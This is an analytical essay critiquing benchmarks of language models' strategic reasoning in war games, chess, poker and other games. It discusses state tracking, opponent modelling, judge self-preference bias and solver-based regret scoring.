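A wrong answer in MM-SA-Bench can have several causes. Suppose the question is whether a red tank on a map can fire at a blue one. The model has to find both tanks in the image, know how far a tank can shoot, and work out whether the blue tank is within range. Only the last step is clearly reasoning about the situation. The first is mostly visual perception, and the second is knowledge of the game, which the human volunteers from gaming communities may have had and the models may have lacked.

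The way to find out which step fails is to ask the same question in several versions:

| | Range not stated | Range stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Picture of the map** | Find the tanks, know the range, compare | Find the tanks, compare |
| **Positions in text** | Know the range, compare | Compare |

On a hexagonal map, each cell can have three coordinates that add up to zero, and the distance between two cells is the largest of the three differences, ignoring minus signs. If the red tank is at (0, 0, 0) and the blue one is at (3, −1, −2), they are three cells apart, and a tank with a range of two cells can't fire. If a model gets this right when the text states the range, but fails when it gets a picture and the same range, it has trouble reading the picture. If it fails only when the range is missing, it probably doesn't know the rule. All four versions (text or picture, with or without the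 range) are necessary because a model can have both problems, and fixing only one might not change its answer.

The text version should contain everything in the picture and nothing more. A description such as "the blue tank is out of range" gives away the answer, while a list of coordinates for 60 units might be harder to use than a map. Some of the gap between a model's performance on the picture and on the text could therefore come from how the researcher wrote the description.

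A separate quiz on the rules would show whether a model doesn't know a tank's range or knows it but fails to apply it on the map. The questions could also be asked without the map. Any model that still scores well above chance must be using hints in the wording or general knowledge about battles, which is one possible explanation for GLM-4V's odd results. Yin and colleagues report none of these comparisons, so their scores measure vision, knowledge of the game and inference together.

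It also helps if the correct answer can be computed. A program can work out distances, unit counts and lines of fire from the map and the rules, so it can generate thousands of questions about them and mark the answers without a human expert. It is harder to establish who has the advantage. One option would be to play on from the same position many times and record who wins, but the results would also depend on how well the players handled the position.

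### Keeping track of the game

Since the four models in MM-SA-Bench are out of date, newer evidence has to come from other games. Chess is especially convenient because it allows a test of *state tracking*, in which a model sees only the list of moves and has to work out the position. A program can compute the correct answer exactly by applying the moves to the starting position under the rules. This test is closer to SAGAT than MM-SA-Bench is, because the model can't see the board.

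In *ChessArena* (2025), a competition between language models, DeepSeek-R1 reconstructed the board correctly in 5% of attempts at blindfold play. Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking, a later model from the same family as Doubao-v1, did so in 1%. These exact-match scores may understate the models' ability, because a board with one wrong square counts the same as one that is mostly wrong. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, a model could get 95.4% of squares right and still reproduce only 5% of boards, since 0.954⁶⁴ is about 0.05. A score of 1% would correspond to about 93% of squares. Real errors probably aren't independent, because misunderstanding one move can lead to mistakes about several later ones.

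*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes a finer measure, which compares the sequences of moves that are legal in the model's version of the position with those that are legal in the true one. A misplaced pawn might change only a few of these sequences, while a missing queen usually changes many. The comparison can also reveal errors that don't show on the board. For instance, a king that has moved and come back looks as though it could still castle (a joint move of king and rook), but the rules no longer allow it. The number of sequences grows quickly, from 20 possible first moves at the starting position to 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three, so looking far ahead soon becomes impractical.

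The same paper cautions that a failed reconstruction doesn't prove the model lost track of the game, because it may only have made a mistake in writing the position down. A correct reconstruction is much stronger evidence, because an exact board is very hard to produce by luck.

Illegal moves can also suggest that a model has lost track of the board, and researchers can count them without interrupting the game. ChessArena found that 5.5% of moves were illegal when the board had 24 or more pieces, compared with 1.6% when it had 12 or fewer. This difference doesn't measure state tracking alone, because crowded boards are harder to follow but also offer more ways to break the rules. In the competition's Blitz mode, GPT-4.1 made legal moves 98% of the time when constrained to legal moves and 68% of the time without that constraint. Adding the game's history in standard chess notation raised the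 unconstrained rate to 75%. Giving the same history as a plain list of moves in computer notation raised it only to 70%, which suggests that the familiar format helped as much as the extra information.

Other research tests whether a network can be trained to track a game. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides 10 million games for comparing different network designs on this task. Its results are evidence about which designs suit state tracking, whereas ChessArena evaluates general-purpose models without special training. Cooper's PGN-to-FEN benchmark (2025) is closer to ChessArena, since it tests whether existing language models can convert the record of a game into the exact final position.

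A more recent example comes from poker. Provost and colleagues described each hand to the models in text, and most of GPT-5.3's mistakes about its own cards came right at the start of a hand, so neither vision nor a long list of moves can be the main problem. They saw similar errors in every language model they tested. GPT-4 sometimes got its hand completely wrong, so the newer models have clearly improved.

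## Testing whether a model can read its opponent

"Opponent risk" can mean either the opponent's attitude to risk or the danger it poses. The first, called *risk preference*, is how far the opponent favours or avoids uncertain payoffs compared with certain ones of the same average value. A cautious commander with thirty intact tanks is more dangerous than a reckless one with a single damaged tank. The "opponent risk assessment" in WGSR-Bench tests whether a model can judge risk preference, although the name suggests danger. Yin and colleagues put the evaluation of threats under situational awareness.

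A player can use the current position to estimate how dangerous an opponent is, by looking at how many units the opponent has, where they are and what they can hit. The player has to infer the opponent's attitudes from its past actions, because they don't appear on the map.

### Inferring an attitude from actions

Suppose that half of all opponents are risk-seekers, who attack in 80% of the situations where a sensible player might either attack or wait. The other half are cautious and attack in 30% of them. If an opponent attacks twice, and the two decisions are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this opponent is a risk-seeker:

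(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.32 / 0.365 ≈ 0.88

After only one attack, the probability would be 73%. After one attack and one decision to wait, it would be 43%, slightly lower than at the start, because waiting is stronger evidence of caution than attacking is of boldness.

The player can then use this estimate to predict the opponent's next move. With an 88% chance of facing a risk-seeker and a 12% chance of facing a cautious player, the probability of a third attack is 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 74%.

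The 88% depends on the assumptions. If the second attack just continues the first, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 73%. If only one opponent in ten is a risk-seeker, two independent attacks raise the probability from 10% to only 44%. Reading an opponent well therefore requires knowing how each type behaves, how common each type is, and which actions count as separate decisions.

### A taste for risk or a mistake about the odds

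Even a long record of attacks may not reveal why the opponent attacks. Suppose that an attack gains ten points if it succeeds and loses ten if it fails, while waiting changes nothing. The true chance of success is 40%, so attacking loses two points on average. An opponent who attacks anyway might be doing so for either of these reasons:

- It likes to gamble, and values a gain twice as much as it minds an equal loss. Attacking is attractive because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1.
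- It values gains and losses equally but wrongly believes that the chance of success is 60%. Attacking is attractive because 0.6 × 1 is more than 0.4 × 1.

An opponent's choice depends on its beliefs and values multiplied together, so one that misjudges the odds can make the same attack as one that likes to gamble. The difference matters when circumstances change. For example, if both learn the true odds, only the gambler will keep attacking.

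One way to tell whether an opponent enjoys risk or just overrates, say, its tanks is to watch it take gambles whose odds it certainly knows, such as a dice roll with a printed table of results. Another is to compare different kinds of gamble, since a player who enjoys risk should be bold with everything, not only with tanks.

The score can also explain an attack. If the opponent is five points behind with one turn left, waiting means certain defeat and attacking gives a 40% chance of victory. A player who cares only about winning should attack, even if it has no taste for risk.

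Yin and colleagues acknowledge that different motives can lead to the same action, and say that a model should consider several explanations. But they report accuracy against fixed answers, and they don't explain how they decided which attitude a player had. Replays don't record motives, so if experts chose the labels after watching them, the test measures agreement with those experts, who could have confused a taste for risk with a mistake or a desperate last attack.

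### The two tasks in PsyR-OM-Bench

The opponent questions in WGSR-Bench form PsyR-OM-Bench (Psychological Reasoning – Opponent Modeling Benchmark), which has two tasks. In the attribution task, the model has to infer from part of a player's behaviour whether the player seeks or avoids risk, or whether the player prefers early or late rewards. In the prediction task, the question states the player's preferences, and the model has to choose the player's most likely next action from several options.

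A model can fail to predict an opponent's move because it misjudges the opponent's preferences, or because it judges them correctly but fails to work out what an opponent with those preferences would do. The prediction task states the preferences, which rules out the first cause.

The scores were as follows. The last two columns are plain averages of the four categories in each task (high risk, low risk, long-term reward and short-term reward):

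| Group or model | Overall score | Attribution | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-level humans | 85.7 | 85.5 | 88.4 |
| Elite humans | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| General humans | 77.9 | 77.4 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3 | 47.9 | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.9 | 50.9 | 42.0 |

People were clearly better at this test than these three older models. Even the weakest human group beat the best model by almost 29 points. Expertise made less difference, with the professional and elite groups practically tied and people with only basic game theory about eight points behind them.

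Yin and colleagues also conclude that the models are better at inferring traits than at predicting actions. All three models scored higher on attribution, but the comparison depends on how many answers each question offered, which the paper doesn't state. If attribution questions had two options and prediction questions had four, R1 would be 6.7 points above chance in attribution and 15.5 in prediction, which would reverse the conclusion.

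The prediction task also requires the model to understand the game. To predict what a cautious player will do, the model has to know which option is the cautious one, and that depends on the rules and the position. A separate question about which option carries the most risk would show whether a model lacks this knowledge. PsyR-OM-Bench has no condition in which the model predicts from the player's past behaviour alone, without being told the preferences, and adding one would help. If a model did much better with the preferences stated, the difference would show how much worse its predictions are when it has to infer them.

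### Answer habits

The models did best at recognising players who prefer long-term rewards. R1 scored 84.0, slightly above the professionals' 83.3, a result Yin and colleagues describe as close to human performance. But R1 scored only 45.2 at recognising players who prefer short-term rewards.

A habit of answering "long-term" would produce the same pattern. A model that ignored the evidence and answered "long-term" 70% of the time would get 70% of the long-term questions right and 30% of the short-term ones. The average of the two scores, called *balanced accuracy*, would be 50% however strong the habit was. Balanced accuracy is therefore a better measure of whether a model can tell the two kinds of player apart.

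If each question had only these two options, the published scores would imply the following percentages. The last column assumes equal numbers of long-term and short-term questions:

| Group or model | Long-term players recognised | Short-term players recognised | Balanced accuracy | Share of "long-term" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite humans | 87.4 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 49.6 |
| Professional-level humans | 83.3 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 47.8 |
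| General humans | 72.8 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.0 | 45.2 | 64.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 | 68.0 | 58.1 | 63.1 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.0 | 41.9 | 61.0 | 69.1 |

On this reading, R1 can somewhat tell the two kinds of player apart, but less well than people with basic training. Its 16-point lead over Qwen3 on long-term players almost disappears, because most of it comes from R1's answering "long-term" more often.

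The test may also have had few questions. After rounding, the three models' long-term scores all match multiples of 1/25 and their short-term scores all match multiples of 1/31, so there could have been as few as 25 long-term and 31 short-term questions. R1 would then have got 21 and 14 right, and the 95% confidence interval for its balanced accuracy would run from about 53% to 76%. R1 probably did better than chance, but the interval is too wide to rank it against Qwen3 or even against the general human group.

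There may have been more than two options. For high-risk and low-risk players, the models' balanced accuracy would be 49% for R1, 43% for Qwen3 and 41% for V3. Scores below 50% are unusual with two options, since a model with no information about the players would average 50%. Yin and colleagues also mention vague phrases such as "moderately high risk", which suggests a scale with more than two levels. But they describe the models' inferences about risk as often near random, and scores in the forties are closer to chance with two options than with four.

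With more options, R1's 45.2 on short-term players could be well above chance, and the case for a habit would be weaker. A table of the answers the models gave would settle the question. Yin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the models may prefer patient strategies by default.

A test can also be designed so that a model can't score points out of habit. In the prediction task, each position could appear twice, once with a patient opponent and once with an impatient one, and the model would earn a point only if it answered both correctly. A model that always chose the patient-looking move would score zero.

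### Inferring depth of reasoning from choices

Another approach is to judge from the model's own choices how far it seems to have reasoned about what its opponent would do, without asking it about the opponent.

In one guessing game, everyone picks a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. A *level-0* player picks at random, so a group of them averages about 50. A *level-1* player expects that average and picks 40, a *level-2* player expects others to pick 40 and picks 32, and a *level-3* player picks about 26. Players at higher levels pick numbers closer to 1. *Cognitive hierarchy* models, from behavioural economics, describe each player by its level in such a sequence.

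But a low level doesn't necessarily mean limited ability. Someone who picks 40 may be unable to think any further, or may have correctly worked out that everyone else is guessing at random. The choice again depends on two unknowns: how far the player can reason and how far they think the others will.

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used this approach because payoffs can be misleading. A player who predicts its opponent perfectly can still earn less than an opponent who chooses at random. In one of the paper's examples, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each loses 8 points, and if both choose B, each gains 1. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Against a random player, the best response is B, which earns 0.5 points on average, while the random player earns 3.

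The researchers had six models play 15 games of this kind in pairs, for 30 rounds each, and collected 14,400 choices. Four of the games were classics such as the prisoner's dilemma and the other 11 had randomly generated payoffs. They then fitted two versions of the theory to the choices. In the level-k version, each player responds to an opponent exactly one level below, with occasional mistakes. In the Poisson version, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Both versions allow levels from 0 to 3, and a model's score is its average level:

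| Model | Level-k | Level-k, with history | Poisson | Poisson, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 1.54 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 1.15 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.44 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.66 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 1.14 |

"With history" means that the model could see the results of all earlier rounds. Seeing these results raised every model's score under both versions, so the benefit of history is the best-supported result in the table. The ranking of the models is much less reliable, because with history Llama came first under the level-k version and last under the Poisson version, although the choices were the same.

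Liu and colleagues regard the method as robust because a model's level hardly changed when it faced a different opponent. But the model had no history of the opponent's behaviour, so it had no reason to play differently. The stable scores show that the measurement is repeatable, not that the model can read opponents. A model that can read opponents should change its play after seeing them act.

They also let each model discuss the game with an adviser, another copy of the same model. They report that this made strategic reasoning worse. It lowered the level of five models, but DeepSeek's rose under both versions of the theory, from 0.66 to 0.95 and from 0.71 to 1.05.

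The lower levels might not reflect worse reasoning either. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Every player above level 0 should therefore betray, so under the theory cooperation can only be a random choice or a mistake. But the instructions described a repeated game, in which cooperation can be sensible. Liu and colleagues also suspect that conversation made the models more cooperative. Finally, the models had to reply with a single number and no explanation, so the results may understate how well they could do if allowed to write out their reasoning.

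### Depth in 13 games

A larger study, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), tried to separate a model's depth of reasoning from the effect of the game. It tested 22 models on 13 games, with 30 runs of each. The models made a single choice in each run and had no feedback. The set included competitive games, cooperative games, games in which one player moves first, and games in which a player doesn't know what type of opponent it faces.

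Their formula assumes that players choose better actions more often but not always. A level-*k* player chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(*γkU*)

where *U* is the payoff that the player expects from the action and *γ* measures how strongly the game's payoffs affect choices. A level-0 player chooses at random, and higher levels come closer to always choosing the best action. The researchers estimated *γ* and the average level, which they call *τ*, for each model in each game.

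It can be hard to estimate both a player's level and *γ* from the same choices. If one of two actions pays one point more whatever the opponent does, a level-1 player with a *γ* of 2 would choose it 88% of the time, and so would a level-2 player with a *γ* of 1. Thirty answers in such a game yield only one number, the share that chose the better action, which can't determine both quantities. Games with more actions give more information, but the method still separates the model from the game less completely than claimed.

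OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 had the highest *τ* in the most games, but none of them led everywhere:

| Game | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, basic version | 4.74 | 1.31 | 0.08 |
| Cooperative, high payoff | 0.63 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| Mixed motives, high punishment | 0.07 | 3.94 | 1.32 |
| Unknown type of opponent, even odds | 4.23 | 4.23 | 4.23 |

Some of the high scores are probably ceilings. Six models scored exactly 4.225 in the last of these games, and Jia and colleagues attribute ties at the top to models consistently choosing the best strategy. If so, the game was too easy to tell the six apart, and their equal scores don't show that they reasoned to the same depth.

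The scores near zero are also ambiguous. In a prisoner's dilemma, the formula never gives cooperation a probability above one half, because betrayal always has the higher payoff for the individual. A model that cooperated in all 30 runs would therefore have an estimated depth of zero, just like one that chose at random. That may be why o1 scored so low in the mixed-motive game, which belongs to the same family as the prisoner's dilemma. In any case, a model whose scores range from 0.07 to 4.74 doesn't have a single depth of reasoning that one game could measure.

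Asking models to reason step by step before they answered had mixed effects. Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game and fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic cooperative game. Giving a model a persona could also change its score. GPT-4o's *τ* was 0.27 higher on average with a female persona than with a male one. But the researchers examined 22 personal characteristics in each of 22 models, so about 24 comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

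Jia and colleagues compared the models with people in one further game, from an experiment published in 1994. The people ranked in the middle, behind 17 of the combinations of model and prompt. The researchers caution that a single game doesn't establish a general ranking.

Both studies also infer beliefs from actions, so they can't isolate opponent modelling. If a model predicted its opponent correctly but miscalculated its best response, the fitted level would drop as though the model had misread the opponent.

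### Watching without playing

A more direct test has the model watch a game without playing. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had three models watch two computer players at rock-paper-scissors and name each player's strategy from a list of 19. Sixteen of the strategies were fixed probabilities, such as half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, and three were rules for reacting to the opponent's previous move. The researchers had programmed the players, so they knew the right answers, which is an advantage over using replays of human games.

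Each match lasted 200 rounds, and the observer could see up to 50 of the most recent ones. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which it named both strategies correctly:

| Players | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rock, against always paper | 57.5 | 21.5 | 0 |
| Mostly paper, against half paper and half scissors | 41.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed probabilities, against a reactive player | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

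Random guessing would identify both strategies about 0.3% of the time (one in 361), so o3 did far better than chance in the first two matches. Its 57.5% is close to the best possible expected score. The player who mostly chose rock is easy to confuse with two others on the list, who also play rock half the time but favour paper or scissors for the rest. Even always naming the likeliest strategy would identify this player from 50 rounds only about 53% of the time. In the second match, that method would succeed roughly two thirds of the time, and o3 fell short of this. Each result comes from a single match, and consecutive guesses relied on mostly the same rounds, so differences of a few points mean little.

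The near-total failure in the third match may be due to the prompt's instructions to count how often each player chose each move and find the closest match on the list. Counting can't identify a reactive player who faces a random one, because a player who copies random moves also chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often. The order of the moves does reveal the rule, since a random player would follow a given rule for ten rounds in a row only once in about 59,000 attempts.

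It is also unclear how the non-reactive player that the models observed chose its moves. According to the description of the experiment, it favoured paper, but the study's list of strategies defines it as choosing all three moves equally.

Wang and Liu also scored how closely the chances of a win, draw or loss under the strategies a model named matched the true chances. This gives partial credit for a near miss, but different strategies can have the same results. Against a player who chooses at random, every strategy wins, draws and loses a third of the time each, so a model could predict the results perfectly without knowing how the other player behaves. The researchers note that a low error on this measure doesn't mean a model can name the strategies.

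A list of candidates makes the test easier to score but also easier to pass, since real opponents don't come from a list. Researchers can avoid the list by asking a player to predict the opponent's next move and then waiting to see it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, did this in the guessing game with a target of 80% of the average. Their system, which several members of the WGSR-Bench team helped to develop, has a language model propose reasons for each of the opponent's moves. It stores the reasons as a network that links what the opponent saw to what it did, and uses the network to make the next prediction. The researchers added the parts one at a time to GPT-4o and measured prediction and winning separately:

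| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With direct links from observations to actions | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps, such as the opponent's beliefs | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With unreliable steps removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With examples of earlier correct predictions | 25.3% | 0.61 |

Better predictions came with more wins, but the two gains weren't proportional. The direct links reduced the error by 12.6 percentage points and raised the win rate by 15, while the intermediate steps reduced the error by only 3.3 points and raised the win rate by 32. Small improvements may matter more once the predictions are fairly good, because only the closest guess wins. The intermediate steps may also have helped GPT-4o choose its own number, in which case some of the gain didn't come from reading the opponent. Telling the model its opponent's strategy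 would help separate the two explanations.

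## Testing whether a model can form a strategy

A plan is harder to grade than an answer about where the tanks are. Several plans may be equally good, and a plan that works against one opponent can fail against another. Both problems arise in Kuhn poker when a player holding the Queen faces a bet. Against the equilibrium policy, calling and folding are equally good. But calling is wrong against a player who never bluffs, and folding is wrong against one who bluffs with every Jack, so an examiner can't grade the reply without knowing how the opponent plays.

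Larger games can also have more than one optimal action in a position. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes chose different actions in the same position in GENSTRAT's generated card games. In the games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve, both actions were optimal in 83% of these disagreements. A test that accepted only one answer would usually have penalised one of the models for an optimal action.

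Researchers have tested whether a model can form a strategy in two main ways. Some ask a judge to score the model's plan against a rubric, a list of qualities with a scale for each. Others calculate the value of the action the model chose.

### A rubric for war plans

WGSR-Bench uses a rubric for its policy questions. These 364 questions form a part called PGG-Bench (Policy Generation for Gaming Benchmark) and cover four types of game. In *non-cooperative* games, each side pursues its own interests; in *incomplete-information* games, the players lack important facts; in *sequential* games, they respond to each other's moves; and in *cooperative* games, they have to coordinate with allies.

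Each question comes with a picture of a hexagonal map, the forces on each side, the recent moves and any constraints. Some questions are multiple-choice, and others ask for a plan in the player's own words. A language model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, judges the answers and gives each one between 1 and 5 points for five qualities:

| Quality | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Accurate claims about the position and the rules |
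| Logical consistency | Reasoning that holds together |
| Adherence to game principles | A plan in line with established strategy |
| Outcome prediction | A sound account of what the plan will lead to |
| Clarity and completeness | A full plan, clearly expressed |

The judge can add a point for innovation. The scoring system also measures the answer's similarity to a reference answer, and it produces a mark out of 100 with weights that vary by task. These two criteria conflict. Yin and colleagues accept that a plan unlike the reference answer may be just as good, but the judge then has to decide whether an unusual plan is also clever, and it has no independent way to check.

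The marks were as follows:

| Group or model | Overall | Non-cooperative | Incomplete information | Sequential | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite humans | 92.3 | 91.5 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 94.2 |
| Expert humans | 80.7 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Claude 3.7 | 56.9 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 50.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 51.1 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
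| Average humans | 45.0 | 42.8 | 46.5 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 30.0 | 24.6 | 32.0 | 35.7 | 33.1 |

The scores don't support the claim that the models are especially weak at cooperation. Yin and colleagues call cooperation the models' greatest weakness because the best model trailed the elite group by 33 points there, but it trailed by 30 to 33 points in all four types of game. GPT-4.1 also did better at cooperation than in two of the other three.

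Three of the four models beat the average human group. This is surprising, because people who knew only basic game theory beat the best model on the opponent questions by almost 29 points. Different models answered the policy questions, and perhaps they did plan better than ordinary volunteers. But the rubric also rewards good writing, since clarity is one of the five qualities and the judge can credit logic and outcome prediction only if the answer spells them out.

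Suppose the five qualities count equally and one volunteer names the best move in a single sentence. The judge might give this answer 5 for facts, 3 for logic, 5 for principles, 2 for prediction and 2 for clarity, a total of 17 out of 25. A mediocre plan with a long, orderly explanation might get 4, 5, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 21. Language models write long, orderly explanations by default, but volunteers may not bother to.

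The human groups may have had an advantage of their own. They took part in multi-round sessions where they made decisions and saw the consequences, and then wrote an analysis of the game. Yin and colleagues describe no such sessions for the models. If the models had none, some of the experts' lead could come from hindsight.

PGG-Bench also doesn't test planning separately from understanding the situation, since a player still has to read the map. A model that gets a tank's location wrong could still plan sensibly from its mistaken view of the battle. The published scores for understanding the situation don't help separate the two abilities, because they cover different models.

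The judge also needs to understand the position to score factual correctness. Qwen-VL-Max, a model from the judge's family, averaged only 44.0% on the situation questions. If the judge makes similar mistakes, it will accept some false claims and penalise some true ones, although the reference answers may help it. Yin and colleagues report that the models' accuracy fell from 60–70% on sequences of 50 to 100 steps to 35–40% on whole campaigns, but the judge may also make more mistakes on long campaigns, which could account for part of the drop.

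### Bias in LLM judges

One of the competing models, Qwen 2.5 VL, is from the same family as the judge and may be the same model. This matters because LLM judges tend to favour their own answers, a bias called *self-preference*.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. To measure self-preference, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that answer. Writing better answers therefore doesn't in itself raise a model's self-preference score.

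All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own by 2.94 places, and the two Qwen models by 0.73 and 0.32. Using a rubric and hiding who wrote each answer made little difference. The average was 1.26 places without a rubric, and telling judges who had written each answer reduced it from 1.24 to 1.15. Judges also ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how much judges favour other models in their family.

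Ansari and colleagues can't say which judges were right, because doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. For each judge, they calculated the share of its own failures that it wrongly marked as passes, then divided this by the share for unrelated models' failures. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

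On the coding tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 2.2 for the smallest Qwen3 model, and not clearly different from 1 for the two larger Qwen3 models. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can therefore make few mistakes and still have a high ratio, if most of those mistakes are in its own favour. On a simpler test of following instructions, most judges had ratios only slightly above 1, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

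Pombal and colleagues also estimated the effect on final scores, using a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria. They compared each judge's scores with the majority vote of five judges and corrected for how lenient each judge was in general. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The largest Qwen3 model gave itself only 0.2, but it was one of the five voters, which makes its scores look closer to the majority.

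In PGG-Bench, Qwen 2.5 VL scores 5.8 points below Claude 3.7 and 6.1 above the average human group. Subtracting a self-preference bonus as large as GPT-5's would not change its rank, but subtracting one as large as Gemma's would put it below the average human group. Neither study tested Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, and the Qwen judges they did test varied, so its rank is uncertain. Self-preference of this size couldn't explain the gap of more than 40 points between Qwen and the elite group.

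A preference for long answers could matter more for the comparison between people and models, because it would help every model that writes at length. In the medical rankings, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher, after Ansari and colleagues controlled for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. This may not all be bias, since longer medical answers may also be more complete. But Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which long answers still got high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

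In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. A panel can't correct a preference that all its members share. Shadarevian and colleagues had four judges from three families score the same 869 reasoning traces, and the judges agreed closely. But they were scoring how much of each kind of reasoning a trace contained, and judges could agree about that and still be wrong about whether a move was good. A better check is to have human experts mark a sample of the answers and compare their marks with the judges' scores. Yin and colleagues' account of PGG-Bench includes no such comparison.

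### Matching a poker solver

A *solver*, a program that calculates a policy close to equilibrium, can replace the judge in some games. In *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used solvers to label 11,000 decisions in six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, 1,000 from before the first shared cards appear and 10,000 from after. The model sees its cards, any shared cards and the betting so far, then chooses an action. Its *action accuracy* is the share of decisions where it picks the same kind of action as the solver, such as a call or a raise. Its *exact match* score also requires the right amount for a bet or raise.

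In ordinary play, folding is so often the right action that a model that always folded would score almost 90%. Zhuang and colleagues therefore included equal numbers of decisions where the right answer was to fold, to call, to check, and to bet or raise, which lowers that model's score to 25%. They also kept only decisions where the solver chooses one action more than half of the time, so that each question has a clear answer.

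GPT-4 had an action accuracy of 65.5% and an exact match score of 53.6%. Newer models haven't clearly done better. Sattiraju's *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players* reports action accuracies of 59.9% for GPT-5 mini, 59.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's, because Zhuang and colleagues gave GPT-4 five worked examples and Sattiraju gave the newer models none.

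However, agreement with a solver doesn't measure how good an action is. Suppose the equilibrium policy calls 60% of the time and folds 40% with a certain hand. Both actions must then have the same average value, since otherwise the policy would always choose the better one. PokerBench would mark a fold as wrong, although it does as well as a call against an equilibrium opponent. It would also treat a slightly inferior raise and a disastrous fold as equally bad. As Sattiraju points out, PokerBench publishes the solver's action but not the value of each alternative, so nobody can calculate regret from the published labels alone.

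Zhuang and colleagues tested whether models with higher exact match scores play better. They trained Llama 3 8B on solver-labelled decisions and saved it at three stages, where it scored 58.6%, 66.0% and 78.3%. Each pair of versions played 50,000 hands, and the higher-scoring version always won, by 25 to 51 big blinds per 100 hands.

The best version of Llama then played GPT-4 and lost by 22 big blinds per 100 hands, although its exact match score was almost 25 points higher. The match had only 1,000 hands, so luck may have decided it. But Llama also responded badly to one kind of bet. After the first shared cards appeared, GPT-4 often bet into a player who had raised earlier, which solvers rarely do. It did so in 15 hands and won all of them. Llama folded too often against this bet because its training examples, in which both sides played near equilibrium, hardly included it.

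An exact equilibrium policy wouldn't have this problem in a two-player game, because no opponent can beat it on average if the players alternate seats. An imperfect copy can lose on average even if it agrees with the solver most of the time, because its opponent may play in a way that exploits the mistakes it does make.

### Regret in solved games

Regret gives partial credit where a solver label doesn't. The regret of an action *a* is

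max *V*(*a*′) − *V*(*a*)

where *V*(*a*) is the player's average payoff after choosing *a*, given what the player knows, and the maximum covers every available action *a*′. If calling is worth 2 chips, raising 1.5 and folding −3, their regrets are 0, 0.5 and 5. Two equally good actions both have a regret of zero, so the score needs no single correct answer.

The value of an action depends on what happens afterwards, so researchers have to assume how both players will continue. Shadarevian and colleagues assumed equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. They solved 27 of GENSTRAT's 50 games, 26 exactly and one with a negligible error.

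In one test, ten models played 1,080 matches in these games against the equilibrium policy. Each model played both seats of the same deals, so the best result it could expect was to break even. The five frontier models averaged −0.004 chips per deal, and the three weakest lost 0.88. Shadarevian and colleagues infer that almost every move by the frontier models was a best response to the equilibrium policy. The 95% interval for the frontier models' average runs from −0.24 to 0.28, so the matches alone can't exclude a loss of nearly a quarter of a chip per deal.

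Stronger evidence comes from scoring individual decisions. The researchers calculated the regret of 66,306 decisions from the main tournament, in 24 of the solved games:

| Models | Zero-regret decisions, easiest third of games | Zero-regret decisions, hardest third of games |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 98% | 93% |
| Weakest models | 89% | 69% |

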